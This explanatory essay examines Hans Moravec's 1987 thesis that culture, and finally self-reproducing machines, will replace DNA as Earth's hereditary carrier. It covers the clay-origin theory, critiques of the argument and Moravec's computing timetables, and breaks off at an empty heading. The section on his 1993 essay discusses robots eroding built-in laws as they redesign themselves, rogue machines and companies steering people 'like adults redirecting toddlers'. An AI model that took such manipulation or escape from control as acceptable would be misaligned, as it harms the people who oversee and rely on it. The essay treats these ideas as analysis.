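# Hans Moravec's "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway" (1989)

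## The 1987 talk, the ideas behind it and the book that shares its thesis

In a September 1987 talk called "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway", the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that human culture would replace DNA as the carrier of inheritance on Earth, and that intelligent robots would complete the change. Once machines could build and improve themselves, they would pass knowledge from one generation to the next without depending on human genes. He used the word "Underway" because he thought the change had already begun.

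Moravec was 38 and had directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, since 1980. In *Biography*, he recounts earning his doctorate at Stanford with a camera-equipped robot that a large computer steered through obstacle courses in about five hours. Several of his other lectures in 1987 dealt with certainty grids, a way for a robot to map its surroundings from unreliable sensors. But in July he gave the National Youth Science Camp a talk called "Robots: Life All Over Again", so he had already used the biological theme before the September talk.

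That audience had come to the first workshop on artificial life, the study of human-made systems that behave like living ones. Christopher Langton, who named the field, organised the meeting at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico from 21 to 25 September. According to Seth Bullock's *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* (2006), it drew people from computing, mathematics, physics, biology, neuroscience and economics. Larry Yaeger wrote *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987) as a guide to the videotapes he made for colleagues at Apple. He thought Langton's main hope was to find general laws for how lifelike behaviour emerges in any system, chemical or computational. Moravec's claim that life was about to change its material suited such a meeting.

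### The first takeover: clay to RNA

Moravec took his title from a theory about the origin of life by Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow. The theory concerns replicators, which are things that get copied with variations that affect how often they get copied again. Genes are the standard example, but Cairns-Smith suspected that the genes we know were not the first. He thought that one hereditary material had evolved within organisms built by an earlier one and then replaced it, and he called this a "genetic takeover."

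The theory addresses a circular problem in how DNA replication began. DNA needs elaborate protein machinery to copy itself. The only known process that could produce such machinery is natural selection over many generations, and selection cannot start until something is already making copies. Cairns-Smith compared the problem to building a stone arch without mortar, which nobody can do by adding one stone at a time. A builder can do it easily by piling up a heap of stones, laying the arch over it and then removing the heap. In the theory, DNA and protein are the arch, and the heap was an earlier replicator that has since disappeared.

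Cairns-Smith's candidate for the heap was clay. The biologist Richard Dawkins gives a long popular account of the idea in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), beginning with an experiment that Cairns-Smith recommended to his readers. The experimenter dissolves a lot of photographer's fixer in very hot water, lets it cool without dust getting in, and drops in one tiny crystal of fixer. The crystal grows and breaks up, and the pieces also grow, so crystals can multiply. This is not yet heredity, because all parts of a perfect crystal are alike and there are no variants to pass on.

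Real crystals, however, have flaws. A patch of atoms may lie at an angle to the rest, or a row may have slipped half a place sideways. New layers tend to form with the same flaw, and a fragment that breaks off can carry it to a new crystal. In the clay hypothesis, these patterns of flaws were the first genes.

To evolve, a pattern must also affect its own chances of further copying. Dawkins imagines a clay whose defects make it dam up streams. More of the same clay settles in the still pools, the pools dry out in summer, and wind carries the dust to other streams, where the cycle starts again. He says this story is his own embellishment. On his web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, which collects references to the chemist's work, Tim Tyler complains that the dust story has since appeared in Cairns-Smith's Wikipedia entry.

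In this account, organic molecules first helped clays to spread. Small amounts of carboxymethyl cellulose break up montmorillonite, a common clay mineral, and still smaller amounts help its particles stick together. Oil companies use tannins to make mud easier to drill. A lineage of clay that happened to help form useful molecules like these would spread faster than its rivals. At this stage nothing copies the molecules, so each generation of clay has to make them afresh. Cairns-Smith suggested that RNA, the chemical relative of DNA, began in this way, as a coating on clay particles.

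Then RNA, or something like it, began to copy itself. At first this only supplied the clay with RNA more efficiently. But selection could now act on the RNA directly, and RNA replicated so much better than the crystals that it eventually replaced them. DNA came later. Cairns-Smith thought the DNA and protein system might be as young as three billion years, and Dawkins allows that there may have been a series of such replacements.

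Nobody has convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay. Moravec mostly borrowed the theory's sequence of events, in which a newcomer starts by helping its host, the host does better by producing more of it, and eventually the newcomer can manage without the host.

### Earlier versions of the forecast

Dawkins had already suggested that a similar takeover might be happening in the present. He proposed in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), that ideas which spread from brain to brain are replicators too. Ten years later, in *The Blind Watchmaker*, he connected memes with the clay theory of life's origin. Genes built bodies, bodies grew brains, and brains produced language and tradition, which made a new kind of replicator possible. These patterns of information copy themselves between brains, books and computers, and they change many orders of magnitude faster than DNA. If a new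 takeover was beginning, Dawkins wrote, it might leave both DNA and its "grandparent clay" far behind, and "we may be sure that computers will be in the van".

Dawkins then imagined a robot Cairns-Smith, far in the future, who writes a book called *Electronic Takeover* and scandalises other robots with the theory that their ancestors were made of carbon. He called this science fiction and returned to his main subject. Moravec offered a date and an account of how computers would come to do without the people who build them, both of which are missing from Dawkins's passage.

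The idea that machines will succeed humans is much older than the idea of memes. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published "Darwin Among the Machines". Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" as masters of the earth. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and suggested that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. The blog Rough Type reprints the essay in full.

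Butler expected humans to survive comfortably under the machines, much as horses and dogs do under humans. The machines would need human help to reproduce, so they would treat humans well. Butler conceded that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, but he found this hard to picture. He ended by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. Moravec's forecast depends on the possibility Butler set aside, that machines could make more machines without human help. If they can, Butler's reason for expecting kind treatment is gone.

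Moravec was already writing about these ideas as a graduate student. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, an essay dated May 1976, he mainly complained that AI researchers were using computers about a million times too weak for the job. The essay also contains an early version of the later thesis. Moravec wrote that animals that learn after birth gave complexity a new medium to grow in, and that in humans the result was cultural evolution, the change over time in skills, ideas and tools that people pass on by learning and records. He held that culture, much like biological evolution, tries many possibilities, keeps the best and combines successes from different lines, but does so orders of magnitude faster. John McCarthy, one of Moravec's thesis advisers, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976) that he saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would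 yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power.

By July Moravec had drawn the larger conclusion in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), which the science fiction magazine *Analog* printed in February 1979. He described intelligent machines as the last step in a revolution in the nature of life, after which evolution by DNA, mutation and natural selection might be completely replaced. His reasons were largely economic. Machines no cleverer than people would still be cheaper to make and keep, could work in places that kill people, and could work on their own design. In space, communities with more machines per person would expand faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. In the end, he wrote, "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

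Moravec thought this might not be as bad as it sounds. In his view, the machine society could take along the information in human minds and genes, and since everyone dies anyway, people should be glad to see their culture become as capable as possible. For "the egomaniacs among us" he also proposed mind transfer, which he later called transmigration and others now call uploading. A surgeon, probably a robot, opens the skull of a conscious patient and studies a clump of about a hundred neurons. The surgeon writes a program that imitates the clump and wires it in alongside. The patient presses a button to switch between the two. If there is no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and repeats the process with the next one, until the whole mind is running on the computer. Moravec thought a human being could hope to keep up with the machines only after such a transfer.

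*Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977) merged the two 1976 pieces into one essay. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), which was printed in an anthology in 1982, added a reason why nobody would stop developing technology. A country that stopped would lose to its military or commercial rivals, and a species that stopped would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it could not handle. In this essay, Moravec calls humanity's heirs "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny" and says they will inherit the universe "barring prior claims".

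This reasoning does not involve clay. Moravec's reference list in *Today's Computers* does not include Cairns-Smith, and the family tree of life that he drew for the essay runs from non-living chemicals through amino acids and protein microspheres to the first cells, with no mention of clay. (It does place "DNA genetics", with a question mark, well after the earliest cells.) Moravec therefore first reached his conclusion about a decade before the talk, from the speed of culture and the economics of machine labour. Cairns-Smith's theory later gave him a precedent and a title.

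### The talk at Los Alamos

Yaeger wrote his notes on 7 October 1987, about two weeks after the meeting. He had cut about 29 hours of footage to 12, selecting for what he judged to be speaking skill and technical merit, and he kept Moravec's 44 minutes. His judgements are openly personal. He wrote, for instance, that something in the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler's manner of presentation made him cringe.

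By his account, Moravec began nervously, with many jokes that the audience did not appreciate. One was about "symbiotic flint arrowheads", presumably meaning stone tools seen as organisms living in partnership with their makers. Another alluded to *Some More of God's Greatest Mistakes*, a book by a fictional author in Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide* novels. Moravec first discussed cultural evolution and robot experiments at Carnegie Mellon, then turned to when computers would reach human-level intelligence. Yaeger found this part very intriguing and recorded the answer as 20 to 50 years.

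Yaeger's summary, a little oddly, never mentions DNA, clay or the replacement of humanity, and the word "takeover" appears only in the title. He was an attentive listener, but he seems to have come away with the timetable rather than the biology. He also reports no objections from the audience. His summary is weak evidence of how the audience received the thesis, since he gave the talk a single paragraph and was looking for material useful to Apple's work on simulated animals.

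Cairns-Smith, who proposed the takeover theory, gave a 50-minute talk at the workshop on "Materials for Artificial Organisms". According to Yaeger's summary, he argued that certain clays, which copy themselves imperfectly, could have imposed some organisation on the chemicals that came before life. Dawkins, who had already tried applying the theory to computers, demonstrated a Macintosh program that breeds line drawings. Yaeger mentions no exchange between Moravec and either of them.

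In the program Dawkins showed, simulated creatures could evolve only within the range of genes that the programmer had written in at the start. Yaeger noticed this limitation throughout the meeting, and nobody present could suggest a way around it. It was less of a problem for Moravec than for most of the speakers, because the successors to humanity that he envisions do not have to evolve inside a simulation. Engineers build the first of them, and the machines then take over the engineering.

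The date of the talk is slightly uncertain. Moravec puts it on 22 September, the second day, but on Yaeger's tapes it comes just before the closing summary, and Yaeger says the tapes run almost entirely in the order of the presentations.

### Book and chapter

Going by the dates in Moravec's *Publications*, Harvard University Press published *Mind Children*, which shares the talk's thesis, in October 1988, thirteen months after the talk. "Mind children" is Moravec's term for intelligent machines, seen as humanity's offspring and heirs. In February 1989 he spoke at Princeton under the shorter title "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover". The printed version of the Los Alamos talk, Moravec's *Human Culture* (1989), appeared in the workshop proceedings, Langton's *Artificial Life* (1989). Some catalogues date the chapter to 1987 because the workshop took place that year.

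The chapter runs 34 pages, from 167 to 200, which is long enough to cover much more than Yaeger's paragraph suggests. Dawkins's paper on the evolution of evolvability directly follows it in the contents list on the bibliographic site researchr. Cairns-Smith has no paper in the volume. Routledge has reissued the proceedings, with Moravec's contribution as chapter 9. The publisher's description covers only the book as a whole, and neither Carnegie Mellon's record nor researchr's includes an abstract.

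The link between the talk and the book is still fairly secure. Tyler says the talk likened the takeover that human culture would probably bring about to those of the distant past, and he finds the same comparison on pages 3 and 4 of *Mind Children*. There Moravec writes that people now depend on a fast-growing store of information outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs biological humans, but each year machines do more to maintain and extend it. In the book, the takeover will be complete, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job", when machines can handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help".

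Near the end of the book, Moravec borrows Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and adds that humans, having gained partial sight, can now guide the watchmaker's hand. He therefore knew the metaphor by 1988. It is less clear whether Dawkins's page about computers and clay suggested the 1987 talk, and Moravec's own essays show that he hardly needed the suggestion.

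## The argument step by step, and where it can fail

In *Mind Children*, Moravec argues from the history of life to the takeover in about six steps. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from the book, adds detail to some of these steps.

1. Heredity can change its carrier. If Cairns-Smith was right, it did so when nucleic acids replaced clay.
2. Human culture is a second heredity, which people keep outside their genes.
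3. Culture evolves faster than genes, and the gap keeps growing. Learning does not require a new body for each experiment. Language let people share what they learned, and printing and computers sped up the sharing.
4. Machines do more each year to maintain and extend culture. Before long, almost every essential human function will have an artificial counterpart.
5. Eventually machines will maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next, and it no longer needs human bodies.
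6. DNA then loses the evolutionary race to its faster competitor.

Moravec's claims about culture are hardly controversial. People inherit knowledge as well as genes, and modern societies do, as he says, find in years techniques that took biological evolution millions of years. The argument is weakest at its first step, which rests on a conjecture about the origin of life, and at its last, which is a stronger claim than the step before it can support.

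### Mind, body and mind transfer

Moravec thought the two heredities, biological and cultural, already conflicted inside each person. The preview he posted of a later book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1* (1998), sets pictures of a village and a stone axe beside pictures of Manhattan and a microchip. Human biology evolved for the village, he writes, and culture produced Manhattan much too fast for biology to keep up. He is not surprised that people find the adjustment uncomfortable and that some never manage it.

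The conflict is sharpest at death, when the "uneasy truce" between mind and body that Moravec describes in *Mind Children* breaks down. A person's genes usually survive in new combinations in children and other relatives, and Moravec suspects that this regular reshuffling is good for the genes. But much of what the person has learned disappears. Whole Earth Review published his article "The Coming Divorce in Human Nature" in the summer of 1989.

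Death may not harm culture as much as it harms the individual. If frequent death helps genes by making room for new combinations, it may also help culture by making room for people with new ideas. In that case, the loss would give individuals a reason to want to escape death, but it would not help bring about the takeover.

Moravec's solution was to transfer the mind out of the brain. *After Life* considers two easier options and rejects both. Genetic engineers might design better humans, but these would still be made of protein, which is stable only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. Such a person would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Surgeons might instead move a living brain into a robot body, but the brain's intelligence would stay fixed.

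The operation in *After Life* is a more detailed version of the one Moravec imagined in 1976, replacing the brain layer by layer instead of clump by clump. The robot surgeon rests a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments map the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons, so the surgeon can model that layer. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a new one.

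The patient can then think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies and travel between planets as a laser signal. People can also merge their memories. Since other people will usually know more than any one person does, Moravec expects everyone to end up remembering mostly what happened to others. He compares this with sexual reproduction, in which each organism is a temporary bundle of genes. The comparison is awkward for his argument because mind transfer was supposed to rescue the mind from a process that keeps the parts and discards the combination, but in the long run it subjects the mind to a similar one.

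None of the six steps depends on the mind transfer operation. Machines could inherit human culture from libraries and from working alongside people. If mind transfer turned out to be impossible, individuals would lose their chance to take part, but the forecast would still hold.

### Whether the argument needs clay

The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry discuss clay genes in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, in a passage that Tyler reprints on *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, and accept quite a lot of the theory. They imagine a mineral solution seeping through porous sandstone, where water washes away crystals that are too loose and crystals that are too dense block the flow. Some crystals could therefore do better than others. But this is evolution only if a crystal's pattern of flaws reappears in its offspring, and they thought nobody had convincingly shown that it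 does. They also use Cairns-Smith's comparison of clay to the scaffold for an arch to argue against his theory. A scaffold must be easy to put up by itself and strong enough to hold the stones, and they saw no strong evidence that clay meets either condition. Even a clay that evolved might never become complex enough to make RNA.

The chemist Leslie Orgel raised a related doubt, arguing that flaws complicated enough to prepare the way for RNA would probably be too complicated to copy accurately. Tyler collects this and other objections on The Origin of Life's *Criticism* page. He answers that heredity in crystals has better support than heredity in any organic material likely to have existed on the early Earth. That may be true, but it mainly shows that the rival theories also lack good evidence for heredity.

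Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007) tested part of the idea in *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*. They studied screw dislocations, which are columns running through a crystal where its structure has slipped out of line. Cairns-Smith had compared them to the holes in a punched computer card. The team used potassium hydrogen phthalate instead of clay, which is very hard to work with. They split "mother" crystals, let the pieces keep growing with fluorescent dyes present, and compared the glowing patterns that marked the dislocations in mother and daughter.

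For *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old* (2016), the journalist Martha Henriques interviewed Cairns-Smith and several researchers who took up his theory. She reports that daughter crystals inherited their mothers' dislocations quite neatly but typically had at least as many new ones. At most about half of a daughter's pattern therefore comes from its mother, and at most about a quarter from its grandmother. When a useful pattern fades that quickly, natural selection has little to act on. Bart Kahr, who led the work, said that a convincing result could not "go from a frog to a monkey in a single generation".

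Other evidence is thin. Rebecca Schulman, a bioengineer, has made crystals from tiny DNA tiles that store information in the order of the tiles and copy it as they grow. In *How crystals that sense and respond to their environments could evolve*, she and Erik Winfree use a general model of crystal growth to explore how such crystals might evolve greater complexity. This work supports the idea of a crystal gene but doesn't show that clay ever had one. The review *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* mentions published data that seemed to support Cairns-Smith's scenario, but nobody could replicate the results, and the review doesn't discuss the hypothesis further.

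Moravec's argument does not seem to need clay life. The physicist Paul Davies thought there was very little evidence for clay life but that "the basic principle of genetic takeover is sound". According to the review *Origins of Life* (2017), many researchers suspect that early organisms used RNA as their only genetic material before DNA evolved. The review describes this as a less extreme version of Cairns-Smith's takeover. This is also a conjecture, but it is much more widely held than clay life, and it is enough to make a change of carrier believable.

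The shift from RNA to DNA is a worse guide to what happens to the old carrier. Every living cell still uses RNA to carry genetic messages and build proteins, even though DNA took over the storage of genes. DNA could also take over the information RNA already held, because the two molecules are so alike, whereas culture holds almost none of the information in human genes. Only the clay story ends as Moravec wanted, with the new carrier working alone and the old material disappearing. His argument that a takeover is possible can stand without the clay story, but he needs that story to suggest from the past that DNA will become unnecessary.

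### Whether genes hold culture on a leash

A different objection is that culture is a second heredity but can never become independent of genes. In 1981 Charles Lumsden and the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that natural selection on genes keeps culture "on a leash". *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, a mathematical paper that Tyler discussed in 2014, repeats the phrase and explains how the leash is supposed to work. Genes build the brains that do the learning. If people pick up habits that leave them with fewer descendants, selection will favour genes that make people choosier about what they learn, and the harmful habits will decline. The paper concludes that cultural evolution "cannot become completely autonomous".

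Tyler has long expected a takeover much like Moravec's and describes it in several posts, including On Memetics' *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015). Yet he calls the paper's argument a joke. He points out that selection always favoured dodos that survived, but dodos still went extinct. The same reasoning would prove that parasites never wipe out their hosts, yet avian malaria and birdpox apparently destroyed a substantial part of Hawaii's bird life in the late nineteenth century. A parasite is more likely to do this when it can also live in other species. Culture has so far had only human hosts. Networked machines would give it another, and Tyler thinks people should start to worry when that happens.

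Tyler's logic is right, since selection against an outcome does not make it impossible. But his examples do not show that culture is likely to escape, and an older model suggests there is no general answer. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) invented an animal called the snerdwump, which lives in an environment that switches unpredictably between two states. A snerdwump does well if its behaviour suits the current state. It can investigate for itself, which always gives the right answer but uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit. Or it can copy a member of the previous generation, which uses up none of the benefit but risks learning something out of date.

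Copying pays while it is rare, because most of the animals available to copy have investigated for themselves. If every snerdwump copies, nobody is checking the environment and the information goes stale. Selection therefore settles on a mixture in which the share of copiers is

*p* = 1 − *u*(1 − *c*) / [*c*(1 − *u*)],

where *u* is the chance in each generation that something disturbs the environment. In the case Rogers plots, *c* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.8, so about 56% of the animals copy. At that point copiers do exactly as well as investigators, and the population is no fitter than it would be with no culture at all. Selection has shaped how these animals learn, and the resulting culture still brings them no advantage on average. Rogers concluded that biology may constrain some human behaviour tightly and some hardly at all, and that one has to look case by case.

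Using the leash against Moravec also has a simpler problem. Evolving choosier learners takes many human generations, and he was forecasting events a few decades away. Once machines can reproduce unaided, human genes will also have no influence on how those machines learn. If anything restrains the takeover in time, it will be desires that evolution has already given people, such as the desire to stay alive and have children. These might lead people not to build such machines, or to keep control of them.

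### A takeover by human groups

Recent support for part of the argument comes from Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, both at the University of Maine. In 2025 they argued in the journal *BioScience* that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture. Waring and Wood's preprint, *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compares the speed of the two with a formula from animal breeding:

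Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*.

Here Δ*Z* is how much a trait changes in a given time, *h*² is the share of the variation in the trait that is inherited, *S* is the strength of selection and *G* is the length of a generation. A human generation lasts decades, while a cultural one lasts as long as it takes to learn something and pass it on, which can be seconds. *h*² and *S* can also be higher for culture, because teachers correct mistakes and learners choose whom to copy.

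Waring and Wood expect the shift to have three stages. First, genes for learning spread. Then genes and culture evolve together, each favouring the other. Finally, culture solves problems before genes can respond. They think the leash describes only the first stage. Their examples of the second include the tripling of human brain size and the ability of adults in dairying societies to digest milk. Their examples of the third come largely from medicine. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, and a daughter born this way is more likely to need the operation herself. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* adds eyeglasses, which correct eyesight problems once left to natural selection.

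These cases show culture getting ahead of genes in particular matters, but they do not measure how far the whole shift has gone. Waring and Wood propose to measure it by comparing how much of the difference between people culture explains with how much genes explain. That index could mislead, because if every child had the same good schooling, genes would explain more of the remaining differences between them, and the index would fall just when culture was having its greatest effect. Waring and Wood think humans have only recently entered the final stage and are far from completing it, and they accept that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* (2025) reaches a similar view by arguing that weaker instincts made room for learned behaviour, which then made instincts matter less, so that influence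 keeps moving from genes to culture.

Neither theory ends with robots. Waring and Wood argue that culture tends to produce solutions that belong to groups, such as hospitals and states, because people learn from one another. If the transition were ever completed, human societies would be the units that evolve, and they would control even who reproduces. McCall, writing in *Discover*, quotes their speculation that genes will become "secondary structures" that still hold the blueprints for human bodies but are subordinate to culture.

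Waring and Wood's account of learning also shows why machines might make such a difference. Genes are physically copied, but a learner can't copy a skill directly from another person's memory and has to reconstruct it by watching them use it. Software can be copied exactly, so a culture held in machines would behave more like a gene than human culture ever has. This supports Moravec's comparison with DNA, but only once machines can do everything else people do for culture, and Waring and Wood's evidence has no bearing on whether that will happen.

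### From doing without people to replacing them

If machines learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture could survive human extinction. But that doesn't mean humanity will die out, or even lose control. Bacteria, for example, lived without animals for billions of years but have not replaced them.

Moravec himself later described a world in which machines could take over but humans remain. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), robots with human abilities run all of industry and can carry out instructions such as "make a smarter robot". Humans keep the vote, tax the robot companies and live on the proceeds, in what he calls a long and comfortable retirement. The companies obey because their makers have built the law into them, in an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. People may become machines, but they must give up their legal standing as humans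 and leave Earth.

The argument needs further premises to get from independent machines to replacement, and Tyler supplies one about competition for resources. He argues that machines need not be hostile to replace humans, because they will compete with living things for the same resources and be better at getting them. He expects nature reserves for some of the losers, but doubts that one for ten billion humans would survive "significant budget scrutiny". Moravec's retirement plan avoids this competition by sending growth elsewhere. The first fully automated companies stay near towns, but as human labour becomes superfluous, it makes more economic sense to use cheaper sites that are too hot or too poisonous for people. Fast-growing superintelligence can expand into the rest of the galaxy. The plan works only as long as expanding outwards is easier for the machines than using the resources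 people live on.

Moravec says robot companies with the right laws built into them will have "no desire to cheat". But these machines design their own successors, so the laws must survive every redesign, including those no human understands. He admits that accident or malice could produce a rogue, and he wants the law-abiding companies to suppress it together. That might work against an occasional rogue, but it would be much harder if unrestricted machines generally grew faster than restricted ones, because competition would then reward each small loosening of the rules.

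The remaining premise concerns human choice, which could prevent the takeover or help it along. Voters could forbid machines that reproduce without permission, although Moravec had argued in 1978 that a country that stopped developing technology would lose to its rivals. In his 1993 essay, he also gives reasons to doubt voters' power. He predicts that communities that tax the robot companies too heavily will drive them away, and that the companies will understand human psychology well enough to steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Large numbers of people might also choose to be replaced, by transferring their minds to machines.

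If all the safeguards in the 1993 essay held, Earth would be left to DNA-based life while machines and former humans spread through space. That would still be a takeover if "takeover" means that most of what evolves no longer depends on DNA. But the people on Earth would not have been "swept away by the tide of cultural change", as the opening of *Mind Children* describes.

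## The timetable, and how it stands in 2026

Moravec dated the takeover by estimating how much computing a human brain does and working out when a machine of a given price would do as much. That date covers only computing power. The takeover also requires machines to match human abilities, which he expected to follow as programmers learned to use that power.

### From the retina to the whole brain

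He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and he had spent years trying to make robots see. Besides sensing light, the retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second. A computer vision program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's job takes

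1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec equates the retina's billion operations a second with the power of one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time. He estimates that the whole brain is equivalent to ten thousand retinas, or ten trillion operations a second.

The factor of ten thousand is shaky. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he scaled up by the number of neurons. But *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only a thousand. By then he had switched to comparing size, reasoning that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one large one. *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 1999) divides the brain's 1,500 grams by the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina to get a ratio of 75,000, then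 rounds the resulting estimate for the brain up to 100 trillion instructions a second. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he calls this "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he wrote that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He compared neuron counts instead, put the brain at 1,000 to 10,000 retinas, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. Those counts would actually make it ten to a hundred times too high. Sandberg's second calculation does support his conclusion. He estimated that there are 100 trillion links between small groups of cortical neurons, with each link carrying about 100 signals a second, which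 comes to a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to a computer running about three trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one tenth or one hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

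### From computing power to a date

For most of the twentieth century, the computing power that a given sum could buy grew about a thousandfold every twenty years. If that continues, the date of human equivalence in computing power is

*T* = *T*₀ + (20/3) × log₁₀(*B*/*C*),

where *B* is the brain's operations per second and *C* is what the money buys in the starting year *T*₀. In 1990, by Moravec's account, $1,000 bought about a million instructions a second. Ten trillion is ten million times as many, so the wait is 7 × 20/3, or about 47 years, and the date is 2037.

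That is also the later end of the 20-to-50-year range Yaeger noted at the 1987 talk. The earlier end, 2007, was for a supercomputer. The range is wide mostly because it covers different amounts someone might pay for a single artificial mind, so it is a poor measure of how unsure Moravec was of the brain estimate. At this rate of growth, the same computing power would cost about 30,000 times less after thirty years.

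*Mind Children* has similar dates. If computing kept improving at the same rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. The book expects machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, or by 2038. (The book's opening is more cautious, with Moravec allowing "the next century" for machines to become as complex as people.)

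Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the workshop's closing summary, made a similar calculation with Alletta Belin in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990). They assumed the brain has ten billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits a second, for a total of a trillion bits a second, and expected computers to match that by about 2025. Their brain estimate doesn't use the retina, but they cite Moravec for the growth of computing, so the two forecasts are only partly independent.

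Farmer and Belin acknowledged that their brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but noted that this would move the date by only twenty years. Multiplying *B* by 1,000 adds 3 to the logarithm in the formula, and 3 × 20/3 is 20. Under the faster growth of the 1990s, when computing power per dollar doubled every year, the same error would move the date by ten years. This low sensitivity to error is a strength of the method, although twenty years is still a lot for a forecast whose earliest date was only twenty years away.

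Moravec's own dates moved further than that, as his 2004 account makes clear:

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second | When he expected them |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

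The expected date slipped by more than forty years, while the brain estimate rose a hundredfold. At the old rate of growth, that increase accounts for only about 13 of those years. Most of the delay came from giving up on a government project and waiting for computers that ordinary buyers could afford.

None of this arithmetic applies to software. Hardware has a long record of steady growth to extrapolate, but nobody knows how much work is left on the programs or how quickly it is going. Farmer and Belin thought software needed fundamental breakthroughs and would probably delay artificial life more than hardware would. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson disputed Moravec's claim that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. Moravec's examples included chess and speech recognition. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing.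 He said they had worked instead on problems where programs were limited by a lack of knowledge, which faster machines might not do much to fix.

Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers, each with an ordinary computer, would have human-scale computing power in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget could afford supercomputers and have it in year 14. He doubted the ten would succeed, because they could not do enough trial and error. Hanson noted that the model left out how many trials were needed and how fast researchers could make them. Both numbers are needed to get from a date for the hardware to a date for intelligence, and neither Moravec nor Hanson had estimates for them.

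### The hardware arrived early

The supercomputer came on time or a little early. By 2004, Moravec reports, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations a second. The cheap processor had arrived by 2017, thirteen years before the date in *Mind Children*. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card launched that year at $699, has 3,584 cores that can each do two operations per clock tick, at about 1.58 billion ticks a second, for a total of about 11 trillion operations a second. In 2025 Nvidia's RTX 5090 passed the revised figure of 100 trillion at a launch price of $1,999, so the revised forecast of that speed for $1,000 by about 2030 looks close too.

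The cards have too little memory by Moravec's standard. He thought a brain-like computer needed about a megabyte for every million instructions a second, so a machine as fast as the 2017 card would need about 11 terabytes, a thousand times the card's 11 gigabytes.

Moravec also distrusted the kind of hardware that graphics processors represent. In 1992 he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about twice the speed of the computer on his desk. When the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested in 1998 that specialised chips might bring human-level AI sooner, Moravec conceded that graphics hardware was a strong example but thought the advantage "may be fleeting". Graphics processors have since become the standard equipment for training AI.

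### What machines can do

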